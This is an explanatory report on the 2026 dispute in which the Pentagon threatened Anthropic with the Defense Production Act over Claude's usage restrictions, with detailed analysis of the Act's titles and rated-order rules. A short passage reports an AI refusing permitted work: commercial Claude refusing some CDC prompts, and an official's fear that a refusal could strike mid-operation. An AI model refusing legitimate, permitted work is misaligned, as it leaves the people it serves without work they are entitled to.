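# The Defense Production Act threat in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

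## The dispute and the February 2026 ultimatum

The Defense Production Act is a US law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The US military was already using Claude, under contract terms that ruled out two things: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks its targets and fires without a human decision. Hegseth wanted those terms gone. He gave the company three days to agree and named two penalties if it did not. One was the Act. The other was to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security systems. (Hegseth's department, the Department of Defense, now calls itself the Department of War. "The Pentagon"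 covers both names.)

### Claude, Claude Gov and the terms of use

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own. US defense and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Neither side disputes this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic later brought.

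Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of versions of Claude that Anthropic made for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often when the material is classified and are better at handling defense documents, languages important to intelligence work, and cybersecurity data.

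Claude reached the military by more than one route. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, built Claude into its work on classified networks. Then in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a flexible federal contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Under it, Anthropic would help the Pentagon find good uses for AI and build prototypes on Pentagon data. The dispute started over a separate contract to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that the Pentagon opened to about three million personnel in December 2025.

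Anthropic limits what people do with Claude in three ways, and the differences between them affect what a government could compel. It trains the model to behave in some ways and not others, runs safeguards on the commercial version that look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy listing things the customer agrees not to do. Claude Gov has only a limited form of the safeguards. A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitor cannot change what the model does. The court found that the usage restrictions are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of what the Pentagon does with the model. The two restrictions in dispute were therefore promises by the customer, and removing them from the contract would have required no engineering.

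The Pentagon's version of the policy was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two restrictions had been in the policy from the start and were in force when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### "Any lawful use"

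In the fall of 2025, during the GenAI.mil talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit on 9 March, states that by the end of 2025 the Pentagon had extended its demand for the clause to every present and future deployment of Claude, on any system.

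Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026, in the memorandum that sets out his AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he told his commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model follows human values and intentions).

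The memorandum applied the same clause to every AI supplier, and most seemed ready to accept it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to comply (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*). Daniels concluded that Anthropic had little bargaining power.

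### What each side argued

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon and made most of its public case. On 19 February he told reporters that Congress writes the surveillance laws, agencies write the rules under them, and the military complies. He said it was undemocratic for a company to add its own rules on top. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026) also quotes him saying that if China launches a hypersonic missile, there are 90 seconds to take it down, and that a drone swarm may move faster than any human can react. He argued that no private company should set the terms for how the military responds to either.

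The Pentagon also denied wanting the two uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without humans, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. The Pentagon objected to a company dictating terms for its operational decisions, which Parnell wrote it would not allow, as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*.

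In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines" despite clash*, Michael explained why the Pentagon would not put the denial in the contract. He said the Pentagon has to prepare for what China is doing and will never promise a company in writing that it will not defend itself. "At some level," he said, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." He had offered a written acknowledgment of the existing laws and policies, but Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore them.

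The Pentagon also had a practical complaint, which is the most concrete part of its case. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander with only 90 seconds to spare cannot work that way. In January, the military used Claude through Palantir in the raid on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael told a podcast that he had worried afterwards that a guardrail or refusal might take effect during the next such operation and leave troops at risk (Fortune, 2026).

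These are two separate worries, and the contract clause addresses only one. The district court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so a usage restriction cannot stop an operation midway. The model's training can, by causing it to refuse a request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Deleting two sentences from a contract does not change that training. Michael's fear of a refusal is therefore a stronger argument for using a different model, or for testing the present one more, than for "all lawful uses".

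Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made most of the company's case, and he defended the two restrictions on different grounds. His argument about weapons concerned reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and said fully autonomous ones may some day prove critical to national defense, but he wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's lawyers added that the company had never trained or tested Claude for such use. Amodei told CBS News that such a weapon could hit the wrong people by mistake, with nobody clearly responsible for the decision.

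He argued that surveillance law is out of date. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is harmless alone, and until recently nobody could do much with millions of them. A capable model can automatically assemble them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population.

This is a good, direct reply to Parnell. If some of what Anthropic means by mass surveillance is legal, then "all lawful uses" permits it, whatever the Pentagon says it wants. A similar problem applies to the weapons restriction, because the limits the Pentagon pointed to are largely its own internal policies, which it can rewrite.

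Anthropic's position is weaker on the larger question of who should decide. Amodei agreed that Congress should probably settle these things in the long run, but he argued against waiting because Congress is slow and the people who build a model know best what it can do reliably. He also said that in a free market different companies can offer different products on different principles. This free-market argument works well as long as a customer who dislikes the terms goes to another supplier, and Amodei had offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch. However, the Defense Production Act is a way for the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as its supplier and change the terms.

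### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei met Hegseth on Tuesday 24 February. The best account of the meeting is in the August ruling, which relies on a description by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended. The government did not dispute her description.

Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous warfare "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. At the end of the meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.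 Alternatively, Hegseth warned, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, designate Anthropic as essential to national security, and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Press reports usually give the deadline as 5:01 p.m. A senior Pentagon official gave that time in an NBC News report of 25 February, which Anthropic cited in its complaint. Parnell repeated it the next day in a post that Michigan Public (2026) quoted.

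Reporters published accounts of the meeting the same day, citing unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth brought his deputy, two under secretaries (including Michael), his spokesman and the Pentagon's general counsel. One official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial. Hegseth also brought up the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Amodei denied the claim. Before the meeting, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now."

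That remark and Hegseth's line about having many other vendors were both true, but of different networks. The Pentagon could choose among several models for unclassified work, while Claude was the only one running on its classified systems. xAI had just signed a contract to bring its own model, Grok, onto those systems, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. The Pentagon could eventually do without Anthropic, but probably not that Friday, so threatening to compel the company made some sense even alongside a threat to expel it.

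The sources differ on what the Act would have forced Anthropic to do. In Heck's account, Anthropic would have had to supply its services without the restrictions, which sounds like a change to a contract. A senior official told Axios that the Pentagon wanted to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards, which sounds like engineering work. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who described a threat to use the software even without the company's agreement. Perhaps nobody at the Pentagon had settled the point. The difference matters because the law may treat a demand for the existing product on new terms quite differently from a demand for a new product.

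### The Associated Press explainer

*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article from that week, explained the law to general readers. It has circulated widely, partly because Military Times carried it. The headline misnames the Defense Production Act, but the article's text, which Courthouse News Service (2026) ran in full under the same headline, uses the correct name throughout.

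The article dates from 26 February 2026, two days after the meeting and one day before the deadline. The emails between Amodei and Michael came out later, in the court case on 30 June, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) covered them on 3 July.

Grantham-Philips writes that President Truman signed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and that later presidents also used it for purposes other than war. These included electricity and gas supplies in the California energy crisis, food and housing units in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, medical supplies against COVID-19, and baby formula in 2022. President Biden set a precedent of sorts for AI in 2023, when he relied on the Act to require AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump repealed that order when he returned to office.

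The article describes two possible orders to Anthropic. The government could make the company adapt its model to remove the built-in safety limits, or it could strike the ethical restrictions from the contract. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said either would be unprecedented, because the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Dodge and others said a company can object if it does not already make the product or if it finds the terms unreasonable. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, said the government might try to overrule such an objection, and he thought a lawsuit was realistic if neither side gave way.

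Dodge did not expect the government to win that lawsuit. He also thought it might not need to, because the administration was counting on other pressures to make Anthropic give in by Friday. Amodei published his refusal hours after Dodge gave this assessment.

Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on 27 February and confirmed it in a letter dated 3 March. The government had issued no order under the Defense Production Act by 27 August 2026, when the district court ruled. The court referred to the Act only as something Hegseth had proposed to apply.

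## What the Defense Production Act is and who can use it

Nobody who described the 24 February meeting said which part of the Defense Production Act Hegseth had in mind. This matters a great deal because some parts of the Act let the government force a company to do something, while others only let it offer the company money or demand information.

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) originally had seven titles. Title II let the government requisition private property, and three others covered prices and wages, labor disputes, and credit. Congress let those four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act therefore no longer has a title for taking a company's property outright, which would have been the most direct way to obtain Claude. Titles I, III and VII survive, but Congress has to keep renewing most of their provisions.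 Twelve days before the ultimatum, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reported that those provisions were due to expire on 30 September.

### The three titles that remain

Title III lets the president guarantee loans, make loans, buy products or promise to buy them, and install government equipment in private factories. Most recent activity under the Act falls under this title. In April 2026 President Trump invoked it for a series of energy projects, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for work under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). One clause covers moving new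 technology from commercial research into defense use, which is roughly how Claude reached the military. But a company can turn down a loan or a purchase offer, so Title III was no use against a supplier that had already refused.

Title VII contains the definitions and a few other powers. Section 708 lets companies, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements with one another to help meet defense needs. Trump began that process for munitions makers in June 2026 with a White House memorandum, *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026). Section 705 lets the government demand information by regulation or subpoena, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The Pentagon could have used these powers to learn a great deal about Claude, but not to change the terms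 on which it used Claude.

That leaves Title I, which lets the government compel companies to supply things. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reached the same conclusion from the reporting the day after the meeting. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I and called this "an enormous escalation" from the government's earlier use of the Act on AI.

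### What section 101(a) allows

The important part of Title I is one long sentence, section 101(a), which contains three powers:

- The priority power lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts.
- Compelled acceptance lets him make a company take such a contract in the first place, if he finds the company capable of performing it.
- The allocation power lets him direct how goods, services and facilities are distributed, and attach whatever conditions he thinks fit.

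The Act ties compelled acceptance to the priority power. It lets the president require a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress was worried about companies declining orders to avoid giving them priority. The allocation power has no such tie, and its reference to conditions comes closest to what Hegseth wanted. The priority power also exempts contracts of employment, so the government could use it to order Anthropic to perform a contract, but not to make an engineer stay and do the work.

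The president can use these powers only if he "deems" the contract or allocation "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This test is easy to meet because "appropriate" requires much less than "necessary", and because it rests on the president's own judgment, which leaves a court little to review. He does not have to show a shortage, or that he tried other suppliers first.

Anthropic could have cited the Act's opening findings, where Congress describes diverting goods to defense "when national defense needs cannot otherwise be satisfied in a timely fashion". Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would have supported the argument that the Pentagon could meet its needs elsewhere. But a statute's opening findings explain its purpose and do not usually limit the powers that follow, so this argument is probably weak on its own.

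The president does not need a war or a declared emergency to use Title I. Section 101(d) tells agencies to write rules for using it "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". A declared emergency does matter elsewhere in the Act, where it lets the president waive several of the conditions on Title III spending. The Congressional Research Service explains that a pending House bill would allow the priority power to be used only in a declared emergency or disaster. That change would be pointless if the law already required one.

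A stricter test applies when the government wants to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service describes this test as a condition on all of Title I, but the text of section 101(b) applies it only to control of civilian distribution. An order to serve the Pentagon would not have changed Anthropic's service to its other customers, so the stricter test would probably not have applied.

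Title I has one limit that depends on what a product is for. Under section 104(b), the government cannot make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he names, authorizes it. This limit probably helps the government's case more than Anthropic's. Congress considered a kind of weapon that a supplier might refuse to work on, and it required approval from a more senior official instead of giving the supplier a right to refuse. It wrote no comparable limit for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

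Willfully disobeying a Title I order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same penalties as for withholding information. The possibility of prison matters more than the fine, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Under section 706, the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

### Designating a company as "essential"

Hegseth had spoken of designating Anthropic as essential to national security before compelling it. No such step appears in Title I, Title III or the definitions. The government can designate materials as scarce, components as critical and technologies as essential, but it cannot designate companies. The only finding it has to make about the company is that the company can perform the contract.

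Until 2009, the Act had a slightly closer term, "critical industry for national security", which the president could designate, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. Congress struck the term that year, and it had applied only to industries and sectors. Perhaps Hegseth was thinking of the power to designate a technology, or was using "designate" loosely. Either way, a letter from him declaring Anthropic essential would have created no duty under Title I unless he also issued an order.

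### Whether the definitions cover an AI model

None of the definitions mentions software or AI, but several are broad enough to include them. "National defense" means "programs for military and energy production or construction", along with homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity". That last phrase is so broad that a court would probably apply it to an analyst who uses Claude to read intelligence reports, even if the analyst is not producing or constructing anything. According to Rozenshtein, the government already uses the priority power regularly to buy software and IT services.

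The term "services" is broader still. It includes "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. Since 2009 it has also included effort for "other national defense programs and activities". Running Claude for the Pentagon easily fits that description.

A "critical technology item" is a material "directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology", and "materials" includes products of all kinds. Any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense counts as a "critical technology". The government would not need this label to order the existing Claude, since the general wording on services already covers it. The label would matter more if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to build something new, because the definition of services expressly includes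 developing a critical technology item. Whether that wording is enough to compel a new product is disputed.

### From the president to the Pentagon

Section 101 gives its powers to the president, who has delegated most of them. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), which is still in effect, divides the Title I powers among the heads of six departments by the type of resource needed. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles energy, Health and Human Services handles health resources, Transportation handles civil transportation, Defense handles water, and Commerce handles everything else, including AI.

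The order gives the Pentagon the law's main powers only over water, but it also gives the Pentagon two other roles. First, a department can use Title I only to support a program that a designated secretary has approved in writing as necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and the Secretary of Defense gives that approval for military production and directly related activities. Second, Commerce can authorize other departments to put priority ratings on their own contracts. It has done this for the Pentagon, according to NDIA, a defense industry association, which credits the system with speeding up deliveries of body armor and mine-resistant vehicles. A supplier must normally accept a contract with a rating, called a rated order.

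Trump has amended the 2012 order, but not in a way that affects Anthropic. The White House's order of 8 September, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), gives the Interior Department a share of the energy powers and does not change the Commerce and Defense shares. The only earlier amendment it lists dates from 13 March 2026, after Hegseth made his threat, so the 2012 text still applied at the time.

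Hegseth could therefore have approved a military AI program in writing and put a priority rating on a Pentagon contract with Anthropic on his own. He could instead have used Title III to help develop a substitute for Claude, since the 2012 order lets the heads of defense-buying agencies arrange for substitutes for critical technology.

Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order on certain grounds unless Commerce directs otherwise, so Hegseth would have needed Commerce to overrule Anthropic if it had rejected an order on those grounds. Commerce also holds the allocation power, which its rules reserve for cases such as a supply too short for priority ratings to meet defense needs, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) explains. The Pentagon objected to the terms for using Claude and had not alleged a shortage.

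Hegseth therefore did not hold the power whose wording best fits the threat. None of the officials Axios named as being with him on 24 February came from Commerce. A determined administration could still have used the power, because Commerce answers to the same president. But if Anthropic resisted, "invoking the Act" against it would have required at least two departments, and Hegseth had set a three-day deadline.

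Trump could have shortened the process by issuing an order himself or by moving the powers to the Pentagon. He did something similar in March 2020, delegating powers under the Act to the health and homeland security secretaries for the Covid-19 response. Under the 2012 order, the president also has to approve any attempt to control the general civilian market. If the government had wanted Claude for a homeland security program, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to give the written approval.

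### How governments have used the Act

An Associated Press article run by Courthouse News Service lists the best-known uses of the Act outside ordinary weapons buying. Here are those uses, plus the Korean War, grouped by the power the government used.

| Case | Power | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950–53 | Allocation power (Title I) | Rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers |
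| California energy crisis, 2001 | Priority power (Title I) | Made electricity and natural gas suppliers keep serving the state's utilities |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | Priority power (Title I) | Moved contracts for food, bottled water, manufactured housing and electrical repairs to the front |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Priority and allocation powers (Title I); financial incentives (Title III) | Put vaccine contracts first, redirected medical supplies and paid producers to expand |
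| Infant formula shortage, 2022 | Priority power (Title I) | Made suppliers fill formula makers' orders for ingredients first |

Of these five cases, California's is the closest to Anthropic's situation because the suppliers did not want to sell to the customer. Gas companies had begun to cut off Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest utility, when it stopped paying, and President Clinton forced them to keep selling to it. This is a precedent for making a company deal with a buyer on terms it dislikes, but the gas companies' objection was about payment. The government did not use the Act in any of the five cases to decide what a customer could do with a product after buying it.

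The allocation power is the least tested. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented that governments have barely used it since the Korean War. Baker described its broad wording as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". With so few cases, nobody can be confident how broadly a court would let the government use it.

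### The 2023 reporting requirement for AI companies

The government had used the Act on AI developers once before. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies that were developing the most powerful AI models or planning to. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

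The companies had to report on their training activities and how they secured them. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

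Biden used the information power in Title VII. The Obama administration had used the same power in 2011 to make telecommunications companies report on foreign-made equipment in their networks. Biden's order did not tell a company what to build, whom to sell to or on what terms, and a company could report a bad test result and still release the model.

Republicans called even this "overreach", Rozenshtein recalls, and the party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. The charge had some basis in the statute. Section 705 covers information that the government needs to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry can supply for defense. A survey of AI companies' capacity fits easily within that, but a standing duty to hand over safety tests of commercial products is harder to justify under the section.

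Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement but left Section 705 in force. Thirteen months later, his defense secretary was threatening to use Title I against Anthropic. Title I is far more coercive than anything in Biden's order.

Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that AI falls outside the Act altogether, because the government has already applied the Act to AI. But he also thinks the order established nothing about Title I, and the government would have to justify each demand under that title separately.

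## Priority orders and the grounds for refusing them

The government uses its priority power through the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, a Commerce Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule lets suppliers refuse an order on several grounds, two of which closely match the objections Anthropic could have raised.

### How a rated order works

A rated order can be a contract, a subcontract or a purchase order. It has to contain four things:

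- a priority rating, such as DO-A1
- a delivery date ("immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count)
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that this is a rated order for national defense and that the supplier must follow the regulation

The letters DO or DX give an order's priority level. The code after them identifies the program, such as A1 for aircraft, and has no effect on priority. Commerce's list of defense programs has no code for software or AI, so an order for Claude would probably go under A7, electronic and communications equipment, or C9, the Pentagon's miscellaneous category.

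A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. Commerce can also issue a directive instructing a company directly, which normally goes ahead of everything else. The Pentagon can add a rating to a contract it already has, and the supplier must give that contract priority from the day it receives the change. If the Pentagon had done this with its existing Claude contracts, they would have moved up Anthropic's queue, but their terms would have stayed the same.

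A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a DX order on 24 February, the day of the meeting, the company would have had until 10 March to answer. The regulation allows limits as short as six hours, but only for emergency preparedness, which means protecting civilians from disasters and other hazards. These rules did not apply to Hegseth's three-day deadline, because he had not placed an order.

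A supplier has to reschedule other work only if it cannot meet a priority order's delivery date any other way. For example, a company with a DO order due on 3 June might receive a DX order due on 15 July. It can keep its schedule if it can fill both on time; otherwise, the DX order goes first. Between two orders at the same level, the one due earlier goes first, or the one received earlier if both are due on the same day.

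The rating also passes down the supply chain. A company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors, and the semiconductor maker must do the same with its own suppliers. Small purchases, generally those under $125,000, are exempt if they will arrive on time without the rating.

This rule matters for Claude because the military gets the model partly through Palantir. If the Pentagon rated a Palantir contract that depended on Claude, Palantir would have to place a rated order with Anthropic, even if Anthropic had no direct dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic might then have to pass the rating on to the cloud companies whose servers run Claude. But the regulation restricts rated orders for production equipment, including expensive equipment used to provide a service, so nobody could use the rating to buy new servers without specific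 permission. A rated order is therefore more useful for redirecting existing computing capacity than for adding more.

### What a supplier must accept, must reject and may reject

Section 700.13 of the regulation makes two kinds of exception to the supplier's duty to accept rated orders.

| The supplier | When |
|---|---|
| Must accept | In all other cases, even if customers with lower priority have to wait |
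| Must reject, but offer the earliest date it can meet | It cannot deliver by the date in the order, or doing so would delay an order of equal or higher rating that it has already accepted |
| May reject | The buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" |
| May reject | It does not supply the item or perform the service |
| May reject | It makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years |
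| May reject | The buyer makes the item itself (this does not apply if the buyer is the US government) |
| May reject | Filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act |

The mandatory grounds for rejection stop a supplier from promising a delivery date it cannot meet, but the supplier must still offer a later one. The optional grounds let a supplier refuse the order altogether, as long as it does not discriminate among customers. The optional ground for items made for the supplier's own use would probably protect a model that Anthropic had built for internal work and never sold, but it would not protect Claude or Claude Gov.

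Anthropic's best ground for refusal was its terms of sale. Its usage policy had contained the two disputed restrictions from the start, which makes them look "regularly established". But the regulation does not define that phrase, and the government would have two good replies. "Terms of sale or payment" most naturally suggests things like price, credit and delivery, while a usage restriction concerns what the customer does after the sale. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon, so the government could argue that the company's terms were whatever each customer negotiated.

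Commerce's explanations of the regulation favor Anthropic. When the department revised it in 2014, it wrote in the Federal Register that suppliers do not have to fill rated orders whose price or terms are inconsistent with those of similar unrated orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system for Commerce, repeated the point in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), writing that firms need not give rated orders "more favorable terms than comparable unrated orders". Both statements come from passages estimating the economic effects of the changes, so a court would give them less weight than the regulation itself, but they show how Commerce understood the system before the dispute with Anthropic began.

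Under a matching rule, the supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. Together, the two rules suggest that a rated order should affect when the government gets a product, but not the price or terms. A supplier can insist on its usual terms even if they are harsh, and it cannot use the terms-of-sale ground to escape terms it has always offered, even if it now finds them unreasonable. The Associated Press article run by Courthouse News Service is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing the objection as one to terms the supplier considers unreasonable.

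A company may also refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic already supplied both Claude and Claude Gov, so it could use this ground only if the Pentagon ordered something different. The regulation's 1999 edition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (1999), limited a supplier's basic duty to items that it "normally supplies". Commerce dropped that sentence in 2014, but it described its changes to the priority rules as mainly simplifications and clarifications, and it kept the ground for items not supplied. The government would therefore have only a weak argument that suppliers now have a wider duty.

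### When Commerce directs otherwise

Anthropic could not have relied on these grounds completely, because both the mandatory and the optional rejections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce".

If Anthropic had rejected a Pentagon order, the contracting officer would normally have tried to settle the matter first. The Pentagon could then have asked Commerce for what the regulation calls special priorities assistance. It would have had to show that it urgently needed the item and had made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. If Commerce agreed, it could have issued a directive, which a company must obey. The regulation sets no further test for such a directive and requires no prior hearing.

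The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Priorities Assistance* gives examples of cases in which the government may decline to help, including when a buyer is trying to "overcome a supplier's regularly established terms of sale or conditions of doing business". This would have been awkward for the Pentagon, because it is a fair description of what Hegseth wanted. "Conditions of doing business" also fits a usage policy better than "terms of sale or payment", the phrase used in the ground for rejecting orders. But government lawyers could use that difference against Anthropic by pointing out that the rejection ground omits "conditions of doing business". The assistance rule also allows Commerce to decline but does not require it to, so a commerce secretary who wanted to help Hegseth could have done so.

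A directive would not have settled whether the order was lawful. Commerce can override the grounds for refusal in its own regulation, but it cannot give itself powers the Act does not grant. If the Act does not let the government rewrite a supplier's terms, a directive that did so would be invalid. Commerce would also have had to be careful about which kind of directive it issued, because the regulation also uses "directive" for a type of allocation order, which requires a written plan and a shortage or serious disruption of supply.

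A company that objects to an order or directive can ask Commerce for an exception. It must show either that it faces an exceptional hardship that others in its position do not, or that the result is contrary to the Act's purpose. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the company has 45 days to appeal a refusal. In the meantime, it must obey unless Commerce excuses it in writing. This would have been of little use to Anthropic, which objected to what the Pentagon might do with Claude during those weeks. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

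### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

The maximum penalties for willfully disobeying an order are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Congress set them in 1950 and had not changed them by 11 August 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Commerce's regulation used to repeat them, but since 2024 it has referred readers to the Act.

The word "willfully" protects a company that makes an honest mistake. Commerce can tell such a company what to correct, and may treat the violation as willful if the company then does nothing. A supplier that rejects an order in writing, on time and on a permitted ground has committed no violation. The serious risk begins once Commerce overrules the rejection, because a company that still refuses can hardly call it a mistake. The regulation also forbids anyone to influence or permit another person's violation, so an executive who told employees to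 ignore a directive could face charges too.

A company that complies with a priority order may have to break its contracts with other customers. The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* protects it from damages or penalties for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying. Without this protection, the company might have to choose between committing a federal crime and paying damages to its customers.

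A company that complies with an order is protected from damages claims even if a court later finds the order invalid, which makes complying under protest much safer than refusing. If Anthropic had obeyed an order and then defeated it in court, customers who lost service in the meantime still could not have collected damages from Anthropic. It is less clear whether the protection would cover a claim by someone injured by a product supplied under an order, such as a weapon that used Claude and hit the wrong person.

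### An example: more Claude Gov during a shortage

Suppose demand for Claude exceeds Anthropic's server capacity. The company has 100 clusters of servers, all busy and all able to run Claude Gov. Ten are filling an earlier DO order from another agency, and the other 90 serve businesses with ordinary, unrated contracts.

On Monday 3 August, Anthropic receives a Pentagon order for 20 clusters' worth of Claude Gov to help analysts read intelligence reports, starting on 1 September. The order is rated DO-C9 and keeps the existing contract terms, including both usage restrictions.

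Anthropic has until Monday 24 August to answer the order, and it has to accept because it already supplies Claude Gov and the Pentagon has agreed to its usual terms. Its commitments to unrated customers are not a valid reason to refuse. It can charge no more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

Anthropic then has to find 20 clusters. If it can free them up by running its systems more efficiently, nobody has to wait. Otherwise, it must take them from the 90 that serve businesses. The regulation does not rank unrated customers, so Anthropic decides which of them get slower service or none. The other agency keeps its ten clusters because its order has the same rating and came first.

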